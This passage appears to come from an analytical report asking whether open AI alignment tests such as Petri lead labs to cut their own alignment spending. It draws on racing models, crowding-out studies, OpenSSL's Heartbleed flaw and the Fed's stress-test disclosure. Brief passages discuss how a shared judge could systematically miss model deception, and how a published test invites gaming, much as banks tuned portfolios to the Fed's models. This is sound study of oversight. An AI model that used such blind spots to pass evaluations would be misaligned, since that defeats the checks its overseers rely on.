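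The two models differ in whether better security only prevents losses or also wins business. In the first, the amount a firm can lose is fixed, so help from others leaves it with less to do. In the second, firms compete for customers who care about security, and a firm that becomes more secure has more sales to gain from further investment. Sharing then leads firms to invest more only if customers care enough for the extra sales at stake to outweigh the work that sharing replaces. Which model fits an AI lab probably depends on the kind of failure, since customers are more likely to pay to avoid flattery or deception than sabotage inside the lab.

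### Faster racing as an offset

A lab can also keep its alignment budget unchanged but offset the safety gain from an open test by taking more risk elsewhere. Robert Trager and co-authors have studied this kind of trade-off between safety and performance. A technique that makes safety cheaper lets a developer have more safety, more performance or some of each, and a developer with close rivals has a strong reason to choose performance. Suppose risk is proportional to the speed of development, and a shared test cuts the risk at any given speed by 20%. If labs respond by going 25% faster, risk returns to its original level, and if they go faster still, it ends up higher than before the test.

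Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of this offset in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs start with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A lab that finishes earlier than its rivals is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

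Taking longer usually helps because safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. But a racing lab needs a larger safety benefit to accept a delay than it would under a common rule. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole race. Under a common rule, all three labs would delay another month if that reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab would need a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 from the lower odds of winning the prize if it delays.

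In the baseline, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. All three figures are inputs to the model, and the last two come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then makes safety research more productive but keeps its share of computing power at 5%. The percentages in the last column of the table are calculated from the others.

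| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old pace | Research share after labs respond | Risk after labs respond | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

The labs speed up because better safety research reduces the danger ahead. Another month of delay then prevents slightly less harm than before, which is too little to justify waiting by the racing lab's standard. In the last row, the labs have no more computing power to move into research, so the loss would probably be larger if they could go faster.

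Even so, about two thirds or more of the gain remains in each row. If the model is roughly right, racing reduces the benefit to expect from shared safety work but is a poor reason to withhold it. The number of racing labs matters at least as much. Having two labs instead of three lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, a larger drop than labs get from making safety research one and a half times as productive.

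The table doesn't show whether labs would cut their alignment budgets, because Gan fixes the safety share. In the model, labs earn nothing from serving customers, so a lab that could choose its safety share would move the computing power it uses to serve them into safety. The offset of 26–34% reflects only changes in the labs' speed, and any crowding out of safety spending would add to it. There is also no evidence that a tool like Petri makes safety research as a whole 25% more productive.

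The model can still be used to estimate what would happen if labs put what they save on testing into the race. Putting one more percentage point of computing power, a fifth of the safety share, into capability research brings a lab's arrival forward by 0.11 months, or about three days. If all three labs did this, the baseline figures imply that the risk of catastrophe would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The labs in the model could also have taken that computing power from their customers at any time, but they don't because at that pace the added danger outweighs the better odds of winning.

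These numbers all depend on the chosen scenario. For example, if a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, labs in the model never choose the 50% research share that Gan assumes, however strong or weak the competition is.

Gan finds that if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead. This result doesn't support open alignment tests, since they leave private the capability findings that help a lab win the race.

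### A provider's safety work and its customers' spending

Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models safety budgets, but for everyday accidents rather than catastrophes. In Tsoy's setup, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers unqualified legal advice. The provider can train the model to be safer for all of them, and each agency can add safety training with its own data. The agencies bear the cost of accidents.

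Each firm has a level of protection, K, above which more safety training isn't worth the expense. K is measured in examples of the firm's own training data. A provider's n training examples are worth n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data fits the firm's task less well. The firm adds K − n^ρ examples, or none if that is negative. With K = 50 and ρ = 0.5, a provider's 900 examples are worth 30 of the firm's, so the firm cuts its own from 50 to 20. If the provider uses 3,600, the firm adds none, but its protection rises from 50 to 60. As in the one-lab model, the firm spends less as the provider does more, but total protection never falls.

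In Tsoy's model, competition generally raises firms' spending on their own safety above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each firm spends partly to win business from the others. In Gan's model, competition makes everyone less safe. The two results don't really conflict, because Tsoy's firms pay for their own accidents and aren't slowed down by safety, whereas Gan's labs impose most of the danger on others and fall behind when they wait. Even in Tsoy's model, the safety benefit of competition is limited, because when there are more firms, each has less profit to protect and spends less on safety.

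The provider, however, may do too little work on safety. It benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with each firm separately, and it captures only part of the value it creates. The firms together might be willing to pay for a safer model, but they don't negotiate as a group. The three labs that wouldn't build a $60 million test have the same problem. The problem should be worse for an organisation that maintains a free test and collects no fees, unless it uses the test itself or has donors.

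Tsoy also considers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Firms that rely on these models generally end up with less protection than firms with a commercial provider, because no provider keeps adding safety work that benefits them all. Similarly, an open test that nobody pays to update may save labs money at first but later leave them with less protection than they think they have.

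Laufer and co-authors (2025) modelled a simpler market with one provider and one firm, and found that weak safety rules can backfire. If a rule obliges only the firm that adapts a model to reach some minimum, the provider can do less and leave the firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum level of safety never reduces the combined safety work, although a very strict one may drive firms or the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simple cost curve and lack of direct competition and bargaining. In theory, then, a regulator's minimum based on an open test could backfire, but this seems to depend on fairly particular assumptions.

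### Why a lab may want safer rivals

If a failure at one lab hurts the others, each lab has a selfish reason to share safety work. The damage may be physical, as in Gan's model, or come through frightened customers and new regulation. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost our lab $300 million. If our lab shares a test that lowers the chance to 15%, it reduces its own expected loss by $15 million. If the rival speeds up and loses 30% of the improvement, sharing the test is still worth $10.5 million to our lab. That is well above the $3 million of business the lab loses in the earlier example by saving a rival $30 million.

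Sharing a test prevents a rival's failure only if the rival runs the test and fixes the problems it finds. A failure can also send the rival's customers to our lab, and if they bring in $300 million, our lab no longer shares the rival's interest in preventing it. This holds for an embarrassing chatbot, but not for a disaster large enough to harm everyone. And because a lab counts only its own losses, it has some reason to share, but less than society would want.

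Whether labs go further and keep up their own effort depends on what they expect of one another. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, treat this as a game in which each company either maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development or doesn't. A company cooperates if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

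where p is the chance that the other company cooperates. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it lets the other cooperate alone, and d if neither does. From this they derive five conditions that favour cooperation:

- high trust (a high p)
- shared upside (a high a)
- low exposure (little to lose from cooperating alone)
- low advantage (a low c)
- shared downside (a low d).

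An example with invented payoffs shows how an open test might help. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both maintain their alignment spending and 0 if both cut it. If only one cuts, it gets 12 and the other gets −5. Each company then does better by cutting, however much it trusts the other. Now suppose an open test exposes companies that cut corners, which lowers the payoff for cutting alone from 12 to 8. A company then does better by maintaining its spending if the chance that the other does the same is above 71%. If the test also makes good alignment work cheaper, so that the payoff for maintaining spending alone rises from −5 to −2, that chance only has to be above 50%.

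But the test may also protect companies that neglect alignment. If that raises d from 0 to 2, the required chance goes back up to 67%. This is another form of the free-riding worry, since companies may be more tempted to neglect alignment together if doing so is less dangerous.

Askell and colleagues recommend that companies work together on safety research, including shared benchmarks and datasets, partly because joint projects let each company see what the others are doing. They acknowledge that their game leaves out some features of real competition. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, can cut back on safety without realising it, and may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its commitments. The advantage of being first may be weaker than the argument assumes. Real companies also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because a company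 that cheats can expect the others to retaliate.

Two American industries have tried to regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice among them, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its programme and impose sanctions. If so, sharing alignment tests may do little for cooperation between AI labs unless someone can also check how the labs use them.

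In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) simulated a population of AI researchers who either follow an ethical norm at some sacrifice to themselves or ignore it. If too few people in a group follow the norm, everyone in the group risks a loss. Researchers were most likely to cooperate when groups were small, following the norm required little sacrifice, and people thought failure was likely to hurt them. The simulation concerns individual researchers rather than company budgets, but the leading labs are also a small group, and open tests make alignment work cheaper. The third condition is harder to meet, because labs may conclude from a run of good test scores that they have little to fear.

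Sharing a test is also a smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down. In Gan's model, if only one of the three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, it achieves just 27% of the risk reduction that would come from all three following the rule, and it gives up most of its chance at the prize. Labs are more likely to agree to share tests because they can keep racing, but for the same reason sharing does little to slow the race.

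Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, the companies promise internal controls and outside audits and will meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord has no penalties and no limits on speed. It also doesn't require them to publish the audit results, so a lab that keeps up its alignment work may find it hard to tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

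## What happened to private spending when research and software were shared

Theory doesn't settle whether a shared test lowers a lab's alignment budget. Economists have, however, measured how private spending changed when outsiders provided other things, such as gifts to charity, scientific research and free software. In some cases private spending fell by most of the amount provided, and in others it rose. Few of these cases closely resemble a free tool that competing companies all use.

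### Students playing for money

An experiment gives the cleanest measurement because the experimenter can put two groups in the same situation and change only how much is provided from outside. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested the neutrality result, which predicts that a tax spent on a public good displaces voluntary gifts dollar for dollar.

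Andreoni put economics students in groups of three and gave each student seven tokens per round. Playing a token raised everyone's earnings, while keeping it raised only its owner's. If all three students played three tokens, each earned 61 cents, and no student could earn more by changing only their own number. If all three played six, each earned $1.09, but a student who switched to playing none while the others still played six would earn $2.10.

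Other students faced the same payoffs but had to play at least two tokens, as if a government had taxed them and given the money to the group. Someone who would have played three could now volunteer just one more and still play three in total. If everyone did this, crowding out would be complete, because each required token would replace a voluntary one.

The untaxed students played 2.78 tokens on average and the taxed ones 3.35, including the compulsory two. The two-token tax therefore reduced voluntary play by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5% crowding out. Based on the spread of choices among the 36 students in each condition, the 95% range is roughly 55% to 88%. Students kept the same partners for four rounds at a time, and crowding out rose to 84% in the last round, when they could no longer encourage their partners to be generous in return. Two further groups of 18 saw the payoffs laid out differently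 but behaved much like the taxed students, so the layout doesn't explain the result.

The tax made it impossible to play fewer than two tokens, which explains part of the gap. Untaxed students played zero or one token about 16% of the time, and raising all those plays to two would add about 0.25 tokens to the untaxed average, or nearly half the gap. But taxed students were also more likely to play four or more tokens (39% of the time, against 26%), which the minimum can't explain. Andreoni suggests that people were more willing to be generous once they knew the others had to contribute something. An open alignment test doesn't assure labs that their rivals will contribute, because rivals can download it and do nothing else.

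Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. Their result and Andreoni's both come from a setting that Andreoni designed to favour complete crowding out. The students didn't know who their partners were and had no reputation to protect or cause to support. A lab that wants to attract alignment researchers or reassure regulators has reasons to keep spending that these students lacked.

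### Grants to charities

Earlier studies of real donations had found much less crowding out. Andreoni cites estimates of 5% and 28% for charitable giving and 13% for public radio. These estimates may be too low because events such as hurricanes lead both donors and governments to give more to relief charities. Grants and donations then rise together, even if each grant leads some donors to give less.

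Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to remove this bias. They studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, most of them in social services. To separate cause from correlation, they used an "instrument", something that affects a charity's donations only by changing its grants. Their instrument was the seniority of the state's members of Congress, who influence where federal money goes. They examined how donations changed with the part of the grants that seniority predicted.

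The estimated effect of grants on donations depended heavily on the method. A plain comparison showed donations rising by 2.5 cents per dollar of grants, which is indistinguishable from zero. The instrumental-variable estimate showed donations falling by 76 cents per dollar, with a 95% range of about 18 cents to $1.34, so the true drop could be mild or could exceed the grant itself.

The figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Seniority predicts grants rather weakly (an F-statistic of 7.1, where economists often look for at least 10), although the instrument passed Andreoni and Payne's other checks. Charities in states with more senior delegations also got smaller grants rather than larger ones, possibly because senior members send money straight to people in need instead of through charities. The estimate also depends on which charities are in the sample. Leaving out one type at a time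 gives crowding out of between 55% and 77%, while adding all environmental or all youth charities raises it to around 125%. Chance could explain the difference between each of these results and the main estimate.

A lab would end up with less alignment work than before only if crowding out exceeded 100%. The best estimates from the experiment and the charity study are both below 100%, but the charity study doesn't rule out a figure above it.

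Andreoni and Payne also found that the charities had cut back, not the donors. For each dollar of grants, charities spent 14 cents less on fundraising. Since a dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, this alone reduced donations by 80 cents, while donors themselves responded to the grant by giving about 4 cents more. NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011) gives the same result for a grant of $1,000. The charity spends $141 less on fundraising and loses $757 in donations, so it ends up $384 better off. Reduced fundraising explained at least 72% of the fall in donations in every sample that Andreoni and Payne tried.

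Charity managers may see fundraising as a necessary evil and do less of it when they can. Similarly, the head of a lab's alignment team has to compete with other teams for staff and computing power, and may ask for less if an open test meets the team's most urgent need. The alignment budget would then shrink even though nobody senior had decided that alignment matters less.

It would be easier to keep charities fundraising than to keep donors interested. Andreoni and Payne point out that a government could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations, which is feasible if donations fell because charities put less effort into fundraising. A charity has to agree to terms to get a grant, but Petri's users don't have to apply for it, so there is no similar step at which to require matching spending.

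### Public money paid to firms

Research resembles alignment testing more than charity does. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of work on whether government-funded research displaces private research or stimulates it. Of the 33 sets of results they collected, 11 showed net displacement.

Studies of individual firms or their laboratories and business lines found displacement of private spending more often (9 of 19) than studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14). Displacement was also more common in American data (9 of 21) than in data from elsewhere (2 of 12).

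David and his co-authors declined to draw an overall conclusion from this count, for good reasons. A promising technology attracts public and private money to the same industry at the same time, which makes public funding appear to stimulate private spending even if neither causes the other. Government projects also hire from the same pool of scientists as firms do. Goolsbee (1998) found that higher federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay, so private budgets can rise without buying any more research. Suppose a firm employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and a government programme pushes pay up by 10%. If the firm cuts its staff to 95, its budget still rises from $20 million to $20.9 million. Judging labs by their dollar spending on alignment would have the same problem, since AI researchers' pay can change quickly.

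Most of the studies in the review concern money paid to the firm that does the research. That money may pay for work the firm would have funded anyway, especially if officials want to back likely successes. It can also lead the firm to spend more, because a contract may pay for laboratories and specialised teams that make the firm's next project cheaper, or signal that the government will buy the finished product. Even among studies that find an increase in private spending, the size varies a good deal. Levin and Reiss (1984) found that each public dollar brought between 7 and 74 cents of additional private research, and Levy and Terleckyj (1983) put the figure at 27 cents for American government contracts between 1949 and 1981.

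Mansfield and Switzer (1984) asked research executives at 25 firms how they would respond to changes in federal funding for energy research. The executives said that for each extra federal dollar, their firms would spend 6 cents more of their own money over two years. For each dollar cut, they would spend 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third year. If labs treat open tests the same way, withdrawing a test would not make them rebuild what they had dropped, and might lead them to do even less. Interviews are weak evidence for this, though, and the executives were talking about losing money rather than losing a tool.

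The most careful recent estimate comes from defence research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) comb ​ines data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with data on individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would exaggerate any increase in private spending caused by public funding. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defence research spending as an instrument. When a country's military research budget rises for reasons of war or politics, most of the increase goes to the industries that usually do military work, whether or not they have promising commercial ideas that year.

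One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5–6% more privately funded research. That works out to 50–60 cents of private money per public dollar only where the two sides initially spent equal amounts. The result is good evidence that public money can draw in private money, but an open alignment test brings a lab no cash, equipment or promise of future orders. Some of the best-supported reasons why public funding raises private spending therefore don't apply to it.

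They also found that when a government funded more research in an industry, private firms in the same industry in other countries spent more on research too, even though they had received none of the money. The firms may have been learning from the research without paying for it, or trying to keep up with stronger foreign competitors. A lab could respond to a rival's open test for either reason.

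### Research that anyone can use

Publicly funded medical research resembles an open test more closely, because universities and institutes do the work and publish it for any company to read. In one of the studies in the review, Toole (1999) examined how this research affects drug companies' own research budgets. He divided medicine into seven areas of technology and followed public and private spending in each for 15 years. He controlled for lasting differences between areas, changes that affected all of them in a given year, and how strict regulators were.

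Public basic research was followed by more private research, but only after six to eight years. A 10% larger stock of public research was associated with about 5% more private spending (an elasticity of 0.46 to 0.53). Public agencies may have funded areas that companies were about to enter anyway, and Toole had no instrumental variable to rule this out. The long delay makes this explanation less likely, since officials would have had to foresee the companies' interest years ahead.

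If alignment research works the same way, a lab's spending soon after an open test is released will be a misleading guide to the test's overall effect. The lab saves the cost of building the test almost at once, but any new work the test inspires may take years to show up in the budget. The delay may well be shorter than in drug development because AI development moves faster, but nobody has measured it.

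*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) better separates cause from correlation. At the US National Institutes of Health, panels of scientists score grant applications, and institutes that mostly specialise in particular diseases pay for the best-scoring ones until their money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are similar in quality, so a research area can get more or less money than expected partly by luck. The study linked grants to patents through scientific papers. An additional $10 million of public funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

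This suggests that public research didn't simply replace what companies would have invented. But patents don't measure spending, because a company that gets better ideas for free could file more patents on a smaller research budget. Similarly, a lab with Petri might find more faults in its models while employing fewer people to look for them.

Both medical studies concern knowledge that takes companies much more work to turn into a product. A finding about how a protein works doesn't save a company the cost of a drug trial, and may give it a reason to run one. The same goes for a paper explaining why models learn to deceive, but not for a finished test.

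In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora and co-authors (2023) separated what public science gives companies into published knowledge, trained researchers and inventions. To isolate the effect of each, they used changes in federal research budgets that came from the political make-up of the congressional committees that set them. Published knowledge by itself had little or no effect on research by established American firms. Newly trained scientists led those firms to innovate more, but university inventions displaced the firms' own inventions and reduced their demand for internal research.

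This is probably the best evidence from research for the worry about open tests, because a test is more like an invention than a paper. But the comparison is flawed because Arora and his co-authors suspect that some of the displacement came from start-ups that commercialised university inventions and competed with established firms, and Petri doesn't compete with any lab's products.

Adams's study of 208 industrial laboratories, which David and his co-authors describe, fits the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge. Publicly funded academic research didn't raise the laboratories' total spending on learning from others, but it did raise their spending on learning from academics. They seem to have shifted their attention towards the new source instead of expanding. An AI lab could do the same with an open test by moving people from writing scenarios to reading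 Petri transcripts. Its alignment budget wouldn't change, and whether its models became safer would depend on which job was more useful.

### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

Unlike the research cases, free software is a finished tool that competing companies use at the same time, and most of them pay nothing for it. OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors, is the standard example of how this can go wrong. By early 2014, about two thirds of active websites ran on server programs that used it by default.

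On 7 April 2014, OpenSSL's developers disclosed a flaw that became known as Heartbleed. An OpenSSL feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory. This might include passwords or the site's private encryption key. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. Netcraft, an internet research company, estimated that about half a million secure websites were vulnerable.

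Steve Marquess, who handled the OpenSSL foundation's money, wrote shortly afterwards that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work brought in more, though never as much as $1 million a year, and clients mostly paid for features they needed themselves. One developer worked on the software full time. The code was open to everyone, but each company had reason to leave checking it to others.

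Within three weeks of the failure, the Linux Foundation had set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected software of this kind. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and several other companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the fund soon paid for two developers to work full time on OpenSSL. Google also began publishing its own version, BoringSSL, so at least one large user responded by doing more work itself.

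OpenSSL shows that widely used software can lack money for maintenance even when its users are rich and depend on it. It doesn't show that free encryption software led companies to spend less on security overall, because nobody knows what they did with the money they saved. If each company had written its own encryption, many would probably have made worse mistakes. The harm came from sharing one neglected tool, which meant that a single flaw exposed hundreds of thousands of websites at once instead of just one company.

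An open alignment test can fail in the same way, and the failure may be harder to notice. If Petri's judge consistently misses some kind of deception, every lab that relies on its scores will miss it too. Once somebody had found Heartbleed, it was easy to demonstrate by sending a message to a server and seeing what came back, whereas a test that misses a fault reports a good score. A flaw in an alignment test could therefore take much longer to cause the kind of embarrassment that brought money to OpenSSL.

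Petri starts from a better position than OpenSSL did, because Anthropic needed Petri for its own models, while no large company had taken responsibility for OpenSSL. But Petri's maintenance now depends on Meridian Labs, which has no models of its own.

### Firms that contribute get more out

Free-riding looks less attractive if contributing to a shared tool makes a firm better at using it. Nagle (2018), in *Learning by Contributing*, examined this for Linux, a free operating system that many companies use and some pay their employees to improve. The productivity gain from using Linux was up to 100% larger for firms that contributed to it than for firms that only used it.

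Engineers who write code for Linux learn how it works and get feedback from other experts, and their firm then uses what they learned in its own systems. This resembles the argument about absorptive capacity, except that the firm learns by working on the shared tool itself. But firms chose whether to contribute, and those with unusually good engineers may both contribute more and use Linux better. If so, telling a firm with weaker engineers to contribute would achieve less. The 100% figure is also the top of the range.

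Such gains are probably not large for every tool, since so few companies helped with OpenSSL. The difference may be that firms adapt Linux to their own needs, so understanding it helps them every day, while most OpenSSL users install it and never look at it again. Labs can use Petri either way. A lab that writes new scenarios and improves the judge learns what the test misses, and its competitors can't get that knowledge by downloading the improved version.

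Nagle's result is encouraging but only indirect evidence about open tests, because he measured how productively firms used the software, not what they spent. A lab that learns more from Petri by contributing to it has a selfish reason to keep some alignment researchers, though perhaps fewer than it would have needed to build everything alone.

### How closely the cases resemble an open alignment test

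A close match to open alignment tests would be a finished tool, free to competing companies, with a record of what those companies then spent on related work. OpenSSL and Linux fit this description except that they lack the spending record. The research studies have better spending data but mostly concern cash or basic science. The two large crowding-out rates come from students and charities, so they are poor guides to the size of any effect on labs. They still show that people often cut back when somebody else provides what they were paying for.

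| Case | What happened to private effort | Size | Closeness to an open alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxed students (Andreoni) | Fell | 71.5 cents per dollar; almost a dollar when Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated it | Low: clear causation, but no companies, and the students paid the tax |
| Government grants to charities (Andreoni and Payne) | Fell, mainly through less fundraising | 76 cents per dollar (95% range 18 cents to $1.34) | Low: cash for one recipient |
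| Government-funded research, mostly paid to firms (David and colleagues) | Mixed | 11 of 33 results showed displacement | Low: most of the firms received money |
| Defence research (Moretti and colleagues) | Rose | 5–6% more for 10% more public funding | Low, apart from the effect on firms abroad |
| Public medical research and company budgets (Toole) | Rose after six to eight years | About 5% more for a 10% larger stock | Medium: open to all, but far from a finished tool |
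| Public medical research and company patents (Azoulay and co-authors) | Patents rose; spending not measured | 2.7 patents per $10 million | Medium, for the same reason |
| University science and established firms (Arora and co-authors) | Fell in response to inventions; little or no response to published knowledge | Varies by type of science | Medium to high for inventions, though start-ups may explain part of the fall |
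| OpenSSL | Contributions stayed tiny, then rose after Heartbleed | About $2,000 a year in donations, then pledges of at least $100,000 a year per company | High for maintaining the tool; says nothing about total security budgets |
| Linux (Nagle) | Contributors gained more from use; spending not measured | Up to 100% more | High for the tool, low for the outcome measured |

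## What happened when outside safety tests were public: banks, cars and credit ratings

The research and software cases show how companies respond when outsiders give them something useful, but none of them involves a test. Banks, carmakers and bond sellers have faced outside tests whose workings they could at least partly study. A company in that position might do less checking of its own, or it might do the same amount but focus it on whatever the test measures.

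### How the Federal Reserve tests a bank

Every year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, estimates how large banks would cope with a severe recession. In its 2026 scenario for 32 banks, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the test turns such a scenario into losses. The Fed feeds the scenario and detailed data on each bank's loans and investments into 21 statistical models, which mostly rely on past relationships between the economy and bank results. The models project losses on loans, trading and securities, as well as income and expenses. The Fed then combines the results to project how much capital the bank would have in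 each of the next nine quarters. Capital is the money shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Fed assumes that the bank keeps lending during the test, so that it can't pass by shrinking.

For a simple loan portfolio, the projected loss is the amount lent, times the share of it that defaults, times the share of the defaulted amount that the bank never recovers. If a bank has lent $10 billion, 8% of it defaults in the scenario and the bank never recovers half of that, the loss is $400 million.

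Since 2020, a bank's test result has helped set how much capital it must hold. On top of a basic minimum, the Fed requires a buffer equal to the largest fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test, and it plans dividends worth 0.5% of those assets. It then needs a buffer of 3.5%, or $17.5 billion. If the bank can reduce the projected fall by half a percentage point, it needs $2.5 billion less capital, whether or not it has become safer.

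### Why the Fed withheld the details

The Fed has published the results and general method of its bank stress test for years. In 2019 it began to disclose more about the models' structure and main variables, but not the full equations and coefficients. According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, the Fed was wary of full disclosure because it could make the test a worse guide to how banks would handle a shock they hadn't foreseen.

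One fear was that banks would tune their portfolios to the test. Suppose the Fed's model projects a 4% loss on each of two kinds of loan in a recession, but a bank's own records suggest that the second kind, which pays more interest, would lose 7%. If the bank can see the model's coefficients, it knows that moving $10 billion from the first kind to the second won't change its projected loss. The Fed would still project a $400 million loss on that money, while the bank itself would expect to lose $700 million.

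Banks had already done something similar without seeing the full models. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, describes how some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have to keep renewing them, and they would become too expensive as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode supports Barr's worry about gaming, but it also shows that secrecy offered limited protection, since banks needed to know only roughly what kind of recession to expect.

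The other fear was that banks would copy the Fed's models and stop investing in their own. If all large banks judge risk the same way, they may all buy the assets whose risk the model underestimates, and nobody will have a different model that might reveal the mistake. The Fed calls this a "model monoculture". This fear resembles the worry that open alignment tests lead labs to spend less on alignment, and it adds the OpenSSL problem of one flaw affecting every user.

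A bank's own model isn't necessarily a good check, though. The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) cites research in which banks' models gave materially different loss estimates for the same portfolios. The differences may come partly from useful local knowledge and partly from error or wishful thinking. The Fed built its own models partly to avoid depending on the banks' estimates.

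### The decision to publish

In December 2024, banks' trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should let the public see and comment on its stress-test models and scenarios. On 24 October 2025, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose doing so, and published the models' equations, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations at the same time.

The Fed expected academics, analysts and banks to find mistakes in the models once they could see them. Banks would also be less likely to face an unexpected capital requirement, which might make them more willing to lend, and investors could judge a bank's risks better. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, added that the test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that disclosure brings. This is also a strong argument for open alignment tests, because outsiders can't tell whether a judge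 model misses some kind of deception if they can't examine its instructions or see what it scored.

The Fed acknowledged in its proposal that banks might rely more on its models, have less incentive to measure their own vulnerabilities, and find it easier to choose assets that would do well in the test. It still concluded that the benefits justified these drawbacks, although Barr noted that it hadn't tried to quantify the effect of gaming.

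Barr cast the only vote against. In his dissent, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would invest less in their own risk management and would hold less capital above the required amount. He also expected public comment to weaken the test over time, because banks object when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them. Some of the changes proposed alongside disclosure already pointed that way. Barr calculated that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. (The Fed expected a new income model to offset most of this, which Barr doubted would last.)

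He also pointed out that the Fed couldn't make its models secret again if disclosing them turned out badly. An organisation that publishes alignment scenarios faces the same problem, though it can replace them with new ones.

Barr preferred to set capital requirements with fixed rules instead of the test, and to set them high enough to make up the difference. The Fed could then vary the test freely. Banks would gain less from a good result, so they would have less reason to tune their portfolios to the test. However, fixed rules fit individual banks less well.

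The banks wanted the Fed to go further. In a letter described in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal* (2026), six trade groups asked for public comment on all model changes, not just the important ones. They also wanted the models to give banks credit for hedges. That is reasonable for hedges that would still work in a recession, but it could also reward contracts like the cheap ones of the late 2010s.

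In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could correct the models in response to comments before using them. On 30 September it adopted the reforms, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now seek comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total, according to a Brazilian news report (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and only the one that hurts them more will count, which makes it harder for them to prepare for a single scenario. The trade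 groups have since dropped their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

### Did banks do less modelling of their own?

Nobody knows yet how full disclosure affected banks' own risk modelling. The Fed published the complete models only a year ago, and banks don't report their spending on modelling in a form that allows comparison.

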